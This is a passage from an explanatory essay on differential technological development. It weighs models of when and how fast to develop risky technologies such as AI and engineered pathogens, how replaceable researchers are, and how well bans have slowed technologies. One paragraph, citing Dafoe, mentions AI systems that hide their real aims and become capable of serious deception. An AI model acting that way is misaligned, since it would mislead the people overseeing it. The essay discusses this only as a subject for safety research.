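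The answer also depends on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people already alive, most of whom will die of ageing or disease if nothing changes. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years if it goes well. Each year of waiting must then reduce the risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.08. By Beckstead's formula, an AI risk of 10 per cent would justify waiting only if preparation could halve it within about two years. In Bostrom's fuller models, it is also best to launch quickly when the initial risk is low, and the best delay is usually less than ten years when the risk is higher.

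Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to speed up AI if only one of them gives weight to future generations. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the online version opens with a request that readers not fixate on its specific numbers.

### The argument for speeding up everything

Beckstead asked about one technology, but some people argue that speeding up all of them together would make humanity safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner put this argument into mathematical form. They begin with sector-neutral acceleration, in which every technology arrives sooner but in the same order.

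They assume that the hazard rate *δ*(*A*), the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet, depends only on the level of technology *A*. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance that civilisation survives is e^(−*X*).

The proof consists of adding up the same risk by level of technology instead of by date. If technology passes through level *A* at speed *v*(*A*), it spends a time d*A*/*v*(*A*) in each small step, so

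*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*.

Acceleration makes *v* larger at some levels and leaves *δ* unchanged. Every step therefore adds no more risk than before, and *X* cannot rise. If *X* was already infinite, catastrophe was certain and acceleration can't make it more likely.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of technology lasting 20 years each, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent a year, and is safe afterwards. The cumulative hazard is 0.14 and the chance of survival is 87 per cent. At double speed each stage lasts 10 years, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.07 and the chance of survival rises to 93 per cent. People in the faster world might doubt that the speed-up had improved their chances, because between years 10 and 20 they face five times the annual risk they would have faced in the slower one.

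By the same reasoning, stopping all progress is fatal in the long run, because if the hazard rate stays fixed at any level above zero, the risk accumulates until a catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The danger might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

The benefit of a realistic speed-up is small. In one simulation, which starts from a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year today, a leap ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 65 per cent.

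### When safety does not speed up too

The proof requires everything affecting the hazard rate to speed up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. Dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time and a larger *k* means faster growth. A separate safety factor, which might represent laws and protective tools, falls as (1 + *t*)^−2 regardless of *k*, reducing the danger. The hazard rate is their product, (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2).

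Adding this up over all future time gives a cumulative risk of 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and nobody survives. Accelerating from *k* = 0.5 to *k* = 0.75 doubles the cumulative risk from 2 to 4. If safety improves faster, as (1 + *t*)^−3, cumulative risk is 1/(2 − *k*) for any *k* below 2, and the same acceleration does much less harm.

| Growth of dangerous technology | Improvement in safety | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
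|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | (1 + *t*)^−2 | 2 | 13.5% |
| *k* = 0.75 | (1 + *t*)^−2 | 4 | 1.8% |
| *k* = 0.5 | (1 + *t*)^−3 | 0.67 | 51% |
| *k* = 0.75 | (1 + *t*)^−3 | 0.8 | 45% |
| *k* = 0.5, everything at double speed | (1 + 2*t*)^−2 | 1 | 37% |

The percentages are useful for comparison, not as forecasts, because the example's starting hazard rate and units of time are arbitrary. Compared with the first row, speeding up only the dangerous technology nearly eliminates the chance of survival, while doubling the speed of both almost triples it. Improving safety faster helps more than either, even if dangerous technology also speeds up (the fourth row). So whether a faster pace makes people safer or is disastrous can depend on whether protection keeps up.

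This is why the argument for speeding up everything doesn't conflict with differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner hold the order of technologies fixed to study pace. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their proof doesn't cover speeding up AI alone, because that is not sector-neutral, but a newsletter post called *AI acceleration*, subtitled "the solution to AI risk", presented their paper as a model of why faster may be safer.

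It is hard to think of a real policy that the proof covers. Doubling research budgets would speed up laboratories but not legislation. Even general economic growth might not speed everything up equally. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, a commenter raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. If Yudkowsky is right, growth would bring the danger forward by more than the protection.

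### Wealth, policy and the risk of invention itself

In the rest of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a planner choose the safety factor. The planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard rate, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner accepts risky technologies as they arrive. As society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and there is a more valuable future to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, much as pollution is said to do as countries get rich.

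Faster growth then lowers risk in two further ways. It brings forward the period in which people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety, and the expectation of a better future makes the planner more careful now. All this happens only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure this decline with a number called *γ*, and in this model long-run survival is possible only if *γ* is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

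The planner is the weakest part of the argument. Another commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Two rival governments can both grow richer while the danger stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal.

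Risk may also come from developing a technology, as opposed to having it. The economist Charles Jones compares this to Russian roulette. If humanity runs ten experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping after five would raise that to 95 per cent.

Running experiments at the same time might make each one more dangerous, for example because inspectors can't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to the power *ζ*. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and multiplies the hazard rate by 2^*ζ*, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ*−1). It falls by 29 per cent if *ζ* is 0.5 and rises by 41 per cent if *ζ* is 1.5. Good policy widens the range in which acceleration helps, partly because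 the model lets one safety effort cover many experiments at once. That assumption is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

In a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* a year later, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) sound more cautious about unlimited speed. They look for the growth rate that minimises risk and conclude that it is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, at some point the added risk outweighs the benefit of leaving a dangerous period sooner. Because the safest rate is typically above zero, stagnation is a bad plan, but whether the world is now above or below that rate depends on *ζ*, whose value nobody knows.

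### Clancy's model of faster science

Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy when he wrote his report, also counted the benefits of science. He asked whether a philanthropist should make science more productive if that would also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. His model compares the world as it is with one where science pauses for a year. The pause delays the danger by a year but leaves later generations slightly poorer and less healthy than they would have been.

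He illustrates this with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The danger begins when the child is born and adds a chance *d* of dying each year. Pausing science for a year would delay the danger by a year. Without the pause, the child faces one more year of danger, and if the child dies the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. Discoveries take so long to spread that only the grandchild benefits from the year of science, gaining about 0.125 per cent of a lifetime's wellbeing through higher income and 0.261 per cent through better health. The loss equals the gain when 2*d* is 0.386 per cent, so *d* is about 0.19 per cent.

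The full model assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person in the world, whereas the danger begins in about 15. The benefits and harms of science then balance at an extra risk of death of 0.15 per cent a year, or 0.13 per cent with a more realistic account of health. Clancy compared these figures with forecasts from the tournament described earlier. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of 0.0021 per cent a year, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385 per cent, which is still less than a third of either break-even value. With the more realistic account of health, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 if the superforecasters are right, and 48 times as much if the experts are.

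Extinction changes the calculation because it would also destroy everything that might come later. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the present world population's wellbeing, and calculates how high that value would have to be for pausing science to be the better choice.

| Forecasters | Extra risk of death per year | Risk of extinction per year | Future value above which a pause is better |
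|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 0.00016% | about 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 0.023% | about 95 to 470 years |

Many people would expect civilisation to be worth more than 470 such years, but far fewer would be sure that it is worth more than 91,000. The case for faster science therefore depends on which group's estimate is right for an event that has never happened, and only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

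Clancy sides with the superforecasters. The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI also gave higher chances of disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, which looks like general pessimism. When a different set of experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022, their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one happened. This is some reason to trust the lower figures, but one decade with one attack is weak evidence for settling a disagreement in which one group's estimate of extinction risk is more than 140 times the other's.

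He gives the experts a one in four chance of being right. Even if they are, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so a pause would come too late. He also sees an even chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

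Clancy concedes that a 6 per cent chance of being wrong may be too high if the loss is large enough. By the rule given earlier for comparing gains and losses, a 94 per cent chance of being right justifies going ahead only if the possible loss is less than about 15 times the gain. With the lowest of his break-even values, 95 years, faster science stops being worthwhile once the future is worth more than roughly 1,500 years of present wellbeing. Clancy declined to do this kind of calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond historical experience, and it is crude. But it shows that a funder can't ignore the question just because the probability is small.

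Clancy advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, mostly without worrying about how they interact, except in unusually risky fields such as gain-of-function research. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to separate them would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that keeping them apart for a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

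Clancy's model also gives an estimate of how protective a speed-up must be to offset the risk it adds. He assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, so the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average. Starting it a year early adds about one-fiftieth to the total risk of extinction. A grant that speeds up science by a year therefore has to cut the extinction risk in every dangerous year by about 2 per cent. He estimates that a typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only 0.26 per cent. If it has a similar effect on extinction risk, better science in general falls well short of the required 2 per cent, but a programme aimed at detecting and stopping engineered viruses might reach it.

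### Whether a funder can act on such a model

A model can guide a decision without giving a precise answer if every figure an informed person might defend leads to the same choice. Clancy's result for ordinary deaths meets this standard, at least for the forecasts he used. So does the rerun of Beckstead's model for someone who wants to prevent extinction and accepts the newer risk estimates. Clancy's result for extinction doesn't, because the forecasts from his two groups can lead the same funder to opposite decisions.

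A model that fails this test can still be used to identify what somebody ought to find out. Gan does this for a regulator who wants to promise both a cap on the monthly risk from AI and a delay of no more than 12 months. In the scenario, the regulator can't keep both promises under any set of rules if the productivity of safety research is below 57 per cent of Gan's fitted value. The regulator therefore only needs to know whether productivity is above that level. Gan's simplest workable plan, in which a laboratory spends a year on safety research before resuming development, requires productivity of at least 69 per cent of the fitted value.

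These numbers depend on the scenario, but they make the question more manageable because it is easier to imagine evidence that safety research meets a minimum than an estimate of AI's total effect on human survival.

Models are least useful when the only choice is between faster and slower progress. In Beckstead's model, funding an extra year's worth of AI safety research without delaying AI reduces the risk from AI without adding a year of exposure to other dangers. The funder doesn't need to know whether the break-even point is 15 years or 63. This supports changing the order of progress more strongly than changing its speed, provided that the research doesn't also hasten the danger and the funder's contribution is large enough to matter.

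## How far one actor can change the order of progress

Paying for AI safety research reduces risk only if it leads to work that nobody else would have done in time. Critics of differential technological development doubt that one funder or laboratory can often achieve this. They argue that several people tend to make the same discovery independently, and that if one researcher abandons a project, another will take it up. If they are right, funding a project or refusing to work on one only slightly changes when a technology arrives.

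Differential technological development concerns when technologies arrive, so even a small change in timing can be valuable. But the change has to be large compared with the time between the danger's arrival and the protection's. If a vaccine will arrive five years after the virus it works against, bringing it forward by two months helps some patients, but the virus still arrives first.

### How often somebody else would have made the discovery

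The usual evidence for this objection is a list of inventions that different people made independently at about the same time. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, point out that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. They also mention that in 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. According to Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 such cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton added that people had been rediscovering the phenomenon itself since at least the early 19th century.

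In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley argues that if patents should reward only inventions that others in the field couldn't have made, the United States should issue very few of them, instead of about 200,000 a year.

But a list of coincidences can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody kept a matching list of the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate, and finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but much less so for the rest. Potter reports Clancy's tentative estimates as 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries, and an 8 per cent chance that somebody will reinvent a given invention within a decade. The patent record may hide some cases because, as INSEAD Knowledge explains, the patent system gives the whole reward to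 one team, however many inventors had the idea, while science lets several teams share the credit for a discovery.

The most careful measurement comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each protein has essentially one correct structure, so it is easy to tell when two teams have solved the same problem. Journals require scientists to upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a shared database, where they stay hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which a second team had uploaded a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's became public. In these cases, neither team could have copied the other's finished result.

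They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their sample, or about 5 per cent. In one, a team at the University of California, Irvine, and another at Leiden University uploaded nearly identical models of an enzyme complex a week apart. Irvine's became public two months before Leiden's. Without the Irvine team, the structure would have become public about two months later.

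Scientists seem to overestimate how replaceable they are. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, the average respondent estimated a 27 per cent chance that a competitor would publish first while their own paper was under review, but the actual figure was 3 per cent.

Five per cent is closer to a minimum for how often another team would have solved the same protein, because Hill and Stein's main count covers only near ties, in which both teams had already finished. It leaves out rivals who were halfway through or would have started two years later, so the other 95 per cent of projects were not necessarily irreplaceable. Exact duplicates are probably rarer in fields with more open-ended questions. Someone applying DTD would want to know how much later the next team would have finished, and a count of races gives that only for the closest contests.

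Competition is also uneven. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, argue that the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams working on the most competitive proteins uploaded their results two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority ones, but did significantly lower-quality work. So an extra team may add least where a discovery's value is already obvious, and it may also lead to more rushed work.

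Some inventions, by contrast, went unbuilt for a long time even though they were technically feasible. Sandberg calls them "sleeping beauties" and notes that engineers in Babbage's day could probably have built his calculator. Drago adds in *Technocalvinism* that Mesoamerican societies put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

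Like the list of coincidences, this list consists of memorable cases, which weakens it as evidence. But the two lists are compatible if people race towards inventions whose value is obvious and neglect the others. The seatbelt may be an example of neglect. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that somebody could in principle have invented it before the car, but drivers waited decades for it. Few people would have paid for a seatbelt before there were cars. If there is often little demand for protective technologies until the danger arrives, someone who works on them early is harder to replace than someone who joins a race.

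### What it costs to make scientists change direction

A funder who has found a neglected protective field still needs people to work in it, and most scientists are already working on something else. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics, using the NIH's targeted calls, which offer funding for research on a particular topic. Scientists who answer a call on an unfamiliar topic give up some of the benefit of their existing expertise, so Myers could infer how much compensation they need from the terms on which they apply. His model also accounts for competition, since a larger grant is less attractive if many others will apply for it.

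Changing scientists' direction was expensive. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers described a move of that size as a "qualitatively small difference". *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, the American Council on Science and Health's summary of the study, gives a lower figure, an award about 65 per cent larger than the scientist might have received for staying on course. The two figures probably refer to moves of different sizes. The summary also reports that many researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended, which suggests that some of these grants redirected scientists for a few years without building a lasting field.

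The money isn't necessarily wasted, though. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. The summary gives the increase in publications as 16 to 24 per cent. For DTD, however, we have to compare a paper on the new topic with what the same scientist would otherwise have produced. If a call for vaccine research attracts people who were already developing antiviral drugs, the net gain in protection is much smaller than the growth in vaccine research suggests, because some antiviral work is lost.

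Researchers and inventors who change fields may also do less influential work on average. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their previous work across millions of papers and patents. The impact of their new work fell steeply with distance. So ten chemists who move into vaccine research may contribute less at first than ten people who trained in it, and a funder that can wait might do better to support students who haven't yet specialised.

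### Why small fields are easier to move

Even if every recruit is fully productive, the effect depends on how many people already work in the field. Suppose a funder adds ten researchers to a field of 100 and keeps them there for ten years. If progress is proportional to headcount, the 110 researchers do in ten years what the original 100 would have done in eleven, so the field ends up a year ahead. In a field of 10,000, the same ten people would put it less than four days ahead.

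Progress probably isn't proportional to headcount, because people duplicate each other's work and the best projects go first. A more pessimistic assumption is that the rate of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that a field needs four times as many people to move twice as fast. In general, if *N* researchers are already at work and a funder adds *n* more for *T* years, the field gains a lead of

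*T* × [(1 + *n*/*N*)^*λ* − 1],

where *λ* is 1 for proportional returns and ½ for square-root returns. For ten people over ten years, this gives:

| Researchers already in the field | Lead with proportional returns | Lead with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | about 6 months |
| 1,000 | about 5 weeks | about 18 days |
| 10,000 | just under 4 days | about 2 days |

The pessimistic assumption roughly halves each lead but hardly changes the comparison between fields. In both columns, ten people achieve about a hundred times as much in the smallest field as in the largest.

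Suppose the danger comes from the field of 10,000 and the protection from the field of 100. A funder could pay ten people to leave the dangerous field, which would delay it by about four days at most, or by less than a day if employers replaced eight of them. Putting ten people into the protective field instead would speed it up by six months to a year. This difference in field size is a reason to prefer speeding up protective work even if nobody would resist a slowdown, whereas the usual reason is that bans are hard to impose.

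If each of the ten researchers needs an extra $1 million a year, which is Myers's figure, the programme costs an additional $100 million over ten years. A large foundation could afford that. Moving the field of 10,000 forward by a year would take 1,000 extra researchers and $10 billion over the same period, or about twice that with square-root returns. These estimates are good only to an order of magnitude, because Myers's figure comes from the NIH and many fields are cheaper.

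Protective fields are often small because there is little money in guarding against a danger that hasn't appeared yet, though some, such as computer security, are large industries. A field may also be small because its problem is too hard, or because it depends on an invention that doesn't exist yet, in which case extra researchers can do little until it does. Sandberg expects a speed-up to work best for technologies that are understudied, simple or extensions of something that already exists. He argues that the first studies of a subject often teach researchers a great deal, while later ones need more and more effort to find anything new. He also considers it a good sign if the work is unglamorous.

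The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. Drago points out that Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher $1 billion, was turned down, and raised the offer to $1.5 billion. Companies don't pay such sums for people they can easily replace. But the offer shows what the researcher was worth to Meta, not the researcher's effect on AI as a whole. When a top researcher changes companies, one company gains and the other loses, and the technology's arrival date may barely change.

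Someone's position can give them more influence than their share of the headcount suggests. Dafoe left the research centre he had founded partly because he thought he could do more by advising the heads of DeepMind from inside the company. He argues that at pivotal moments in history a lot depends on who is present and what ideas they bring. A headcount model can't estimate this influence, and it is hard to know in advance who will have it.

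### When one willing funder is enough

Another reason to expect more from speeding up than from holding back is that many people can decide independently. Sandberg describes the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many actors can take a step that affects everyone, such as revealing a dangerous secret or releasing a new organism. Suppose the step would do more harm than good. Even if all the actors mean well, each estimates the consequences with some error, and the most optimistic one may go ahead.

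If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a step, a single actor will probably do no harm. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 40 per cent with ten actors and 92 per cent with fifty. A laboratory that refuses to do risky work therefore achieves little by itself if forty-nine others can still do it. Sandberg concludes that the actors need to coordinate, or at least pool what they know to improve their estimates.

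By the same arithmetic, a beneficial project is more likely to be funded when more funders consider it. Suppose ten foundations consider a good protective project, and each has an 80 per cent chance of wrongly turning it down. A single foundation would probably reject it, but with ten there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one pays for it. Sandberg says the curse becomes a blessing here, because the project can go ahead without everybody's agreement.

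Both calculations assume that people make mistakes independently. Foundations that consult the same advisers will tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may be little better than one. This is why Sandberg values a variety of evaluators. One funder can also start a project without being able to finish it. The field-size calculation suggests that a single foundation could noticeably advance a field of 100 people, but probably not one of 10,000.

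A more serious difficulty is that the funder doesn't know whether the project is beneficial. Reagan's missile shield, for example, had a willing funder, but that didn't settle whether it would make anyone safer. A sole funder might be backing a good idea that everyone else missed, or might be the overoptimistic actor in the unilateralist's curse. The best way to tell is to find out why the others refused. If the project fell outside their remit or they had run out of money, their refusals are weak evidence about its risks. If they looked closely and thought it dangerous, the funder has good reason to distrust their own estimate.

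### Whether the path of AI is already fixed

Barnett and his co-authors, writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. This is a much stronger claim than that individual researchers are replaceable. They compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

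Their first reason is that every invention depends on earlier ones, and someone usually makes it soon after it becomes possible. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Their second reason is that competition forces everybody to adopt whatever gives a large advantage. They accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but explain this by the availability of coal, oil and gas, which were close substitutes. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They think AI that replaces workers also has no close substitute, so companies that only build tools to assist workers will lose.

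If Barnett and his co-authors are right that the order in which technologies arrive is fixed, differential technological development can't work for AI. But they also concede that people may be able to delay a technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed order. Suppose two technologies are due five years apart, and a law delays the earlier one by ten years without affecting the other. They will then arrive in the opposite order. The order is fixed only if the later technology depends on the earlier one, or if every achievable delay is shorter than the gap between them. Barnett and his co-authors show that some technologies depend on others, but not that this is true of any particular danger and its remedy.

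Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies similarly that nobody could have built defences against hackers before computer networks existed, but once they did, attack tools did not have to come before defensive ones. He also observes that Mechanize is practising DTD itself, since it is trying to bring about full automation before anyone builds competitive tools that keep people in work. Its essay ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable, which makes sense only if hiring them would make full automation arrive sooner.

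Drago's examples of successful steering are less useful to a single funder. Renewable energy became competitive after years of public subsidy and private investment, and the Apollo programme needed the resources of a superpower. His AI examples are closer to what one actor could do. Google chose to publish the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors did not expect a return. Drago believes that choices like these brought general AI decades closer, and notes that expert forecasts of its arrival have shortened drastically since 2020. The shorter forecasts show that progress surprised the experts, but not that these choices caused it, and another company might have made the same choices a year or two later.

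Dafoe's position lies between these two. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course largely independent of what people want. He thinks this view is partly true because of economic and military competition. A society can ignore a new technology, but if a rival uses it to gain an advantage, the society must eventually adopt it or lose out.

Dafoe's main case is Japan, whose rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan largely did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853, American steamships arrived with cannon, and within a few decades the country had industrialised. Japan did end up with modern weapons, as a determinist would predict, but two centuries is a long delay. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing him, suggested that the delay was possible only because Japan is an island and therefore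 hard to invade. A country or company under constant pressure from rivals would have much less time.

AI companies are under that kind of pressure, and Dafoe thinks major advances in AI can come only within a certain window. Researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks long before they had enough computing power to make good use of them. Once computing becomes cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, so the breakthrough is unlikely to come much later. On this view, a researcher who stays out of a popular area of AI can't expect to delay it by much.

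The same reasoning applies to safety research, which makes it awkward for DTD's supporters too. People worried about advanced AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and turned out to be essential for a useful chatbot. Dafoe guesses that their work brought the method forward by a few years, and that without any investment in safety, companies might have needed about two more years to solve the problem for commercial reasons.

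In the scenario that Gan modelled, safety research halves the remaining danger about every eight months, so the two extra years gained from a whole research field's work would reduce the danger to an eighth. The value of a small shift therefore depends on how much protection people can build in the extra time.

Dafoe still considers safety research a very good bet, but he advises funders to look for the parts of it that the market would not deliver in time. One of his examples is work on AI systems that hide their real aims. A chatbot that ignores instructions sells badly, so its maker has a strong incentive to fix it. But systems capable of serious deception might appear only when AI is already dangerous, so customer complaints would come too late to prompt the research.

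## Slowing a dangerous technology: when it has worked

A funder who pays ten people to leave a field of 10,000 delays its progress by a few days at most. Governments and scientific communities can do more, through treaties, export controls, limits on research funding or an agreed pause. Critics of differential technological development doubt that even these measures work. If they are right, the principle's advice to slow dangerous technologies has no practical use. The historical record only partly supports the critics, since some restraints have largely held for decades while others failed despite years of enforcement.

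### Restraints that failed and restraints that mostly held

Sandberg's examples include encryption and file sharing. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption because it worried about criminals and national security. Its export controls largely failed, since anyone can copy an algorithm and the internet made it easy to trade across borders. File sharing also survived heavy prosecution around the world. Innovation in file sharing seems to have slowed in recent years, but Sandberg attributes this to competition from convenient and fairly cheap streaming services.

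Drug bans have drastically reduced scientific research into recreational drugs. But despite decades of global effort, production and use remain widespread, and criminals have kept inventing new drugs and ways to make them. Sandberg concludes that bans affect research and commercial development more than technologies themselves, because most researchers work openly and depend on funding and prestige, and businesses avoid legal risk. This is encouraging if a dangerous technology still needs years of open research, but a badly drafted ban can stop the people working on protection while criminals carry on.

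A 1995 United Nations protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people has mostly held. The Red Cross welcomed it as the first time governments had outlawed a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle since they banned exploding bullets in 1868. Governments have shown little interest in blinding weapons since, although some have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get round the protocol. Most countries also banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Sandberg thinks these bans have worked simply because hardly anyone wants to clone people.

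Governments could not keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict the raw materials, key components and difficult engineering processes needed to build a bomb. Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than legal rules to keep countries from acquiring one.

From these cases he draws three conditions under which bans can work. The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious. Few people want it. And one authority can decide and enforce. Applying the conditions to his own examples gives a rough picture:

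| Technology | Hard to hide? | Little demand? | One point of control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No | No | No | Controls largely failed |
| File sharing | No | No | No | Still widely available |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, in use | Yes | No | Mostly held |
| Human cloning | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly held |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No, though suppliers are few | Spread slowed |

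None of the three successes had a single point of control, so a technology apparently doesn't have to meet every condition to be slowed. Low demand may be enough, and expensive equipment can partly make up for high demand. But Sandberg chose the cases and then looked for patterns in them, so the conditions are a sensible but untested guide.

He also found that "none of the bans have been watertight." He expects that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that need little equipment, regardless of the law. The unilateralist's curse implies that a ban on such a technology has to restrain even the most willing of many possible builders.

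### What a leaky ban can still do

Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans for being imperfect. He compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but still benefit him. He also argues that opposition can slow a technology without a ban. Protest probably made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody has explored them properly, though it did not end nuclear power. He anticipates the objection that those designs can't have had much commercial potential, and replies that public opinion can radically change how much a technology has. He leaves open whether slowing nuclear technology was good for humanity.

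Bostrom's main worry was about technologies for which a single leak could be catastrophic. An incomplete ban on such a technology can only delay a catastrophe, but the delay may be long. Suppose 100 laboratories could each release a dangerous organism by accident, with a 2 per cent chance per laboratory per year. The chance of at least one release in a year is 87 per cent. If a ban closes 90 of the laboratories, the yearly chance falls to 18 per cent, and the cumulative chance takes ten years to reach 87 per cent.

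A ban that stops nine laboratories in ten spreads one year's risk over ten years. If a vaccine arrives after three years, there is a 55 per cent chance that no release has happened yet, compared with less than 1 per cent without the ban. If nobody is working on a vaccine, a disaster remains likely and the ban mainly postpones it. The calculation assumes that the ten remaining laboratories are no more careless than the others, which is optimistic, because people who ignore a ban may also ignore safety rules.

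### American stem-cell research after 2001

Economists have measured one attempt to slow a technology in detail. Human embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can develop into any type of cell in the body. A team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could fund research on existing lines of these cells, but not the creation or study of new ones. Scientists could still use private, state or local money for new lines if they kept that work in separate laboratories.

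Bush acted because of ethical objections to destroying embryos, not because the research was dangerous. The case still helps us judge restraints because the decision surprised most scientists, who had little chance to adjust beforehand.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates what American scientists would have done without the stem-cell policy by using RNA interference, a method of silencing genes, as a comparison. Like stem-cell research, it had emerged as a breakthrough in American laboratories in 1998 and attracted great excitement, but the government put no new limits on it. Scientists could not easily switch between the two fields, so the policy was unlikely to affect the comparison group.

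The economists started from 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a government review of the field, and 51 on RNA interference. For each year up to 2007, they counted the later papers that cited these, separating those with a corresponding author working in the United States from the rest. A general decline in American scientists' position relative to the rest of the world should have reduced their share in both fields, so the economists could attribute an extra fall in stem cells to the policy and the uncertainty around it.

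American output in 2001 was about 51 per cent below the level expected from the comparison. The shortfall averaged 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, then 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues no longer found a statistically significant gap, but this does not show that output had fully recovered.

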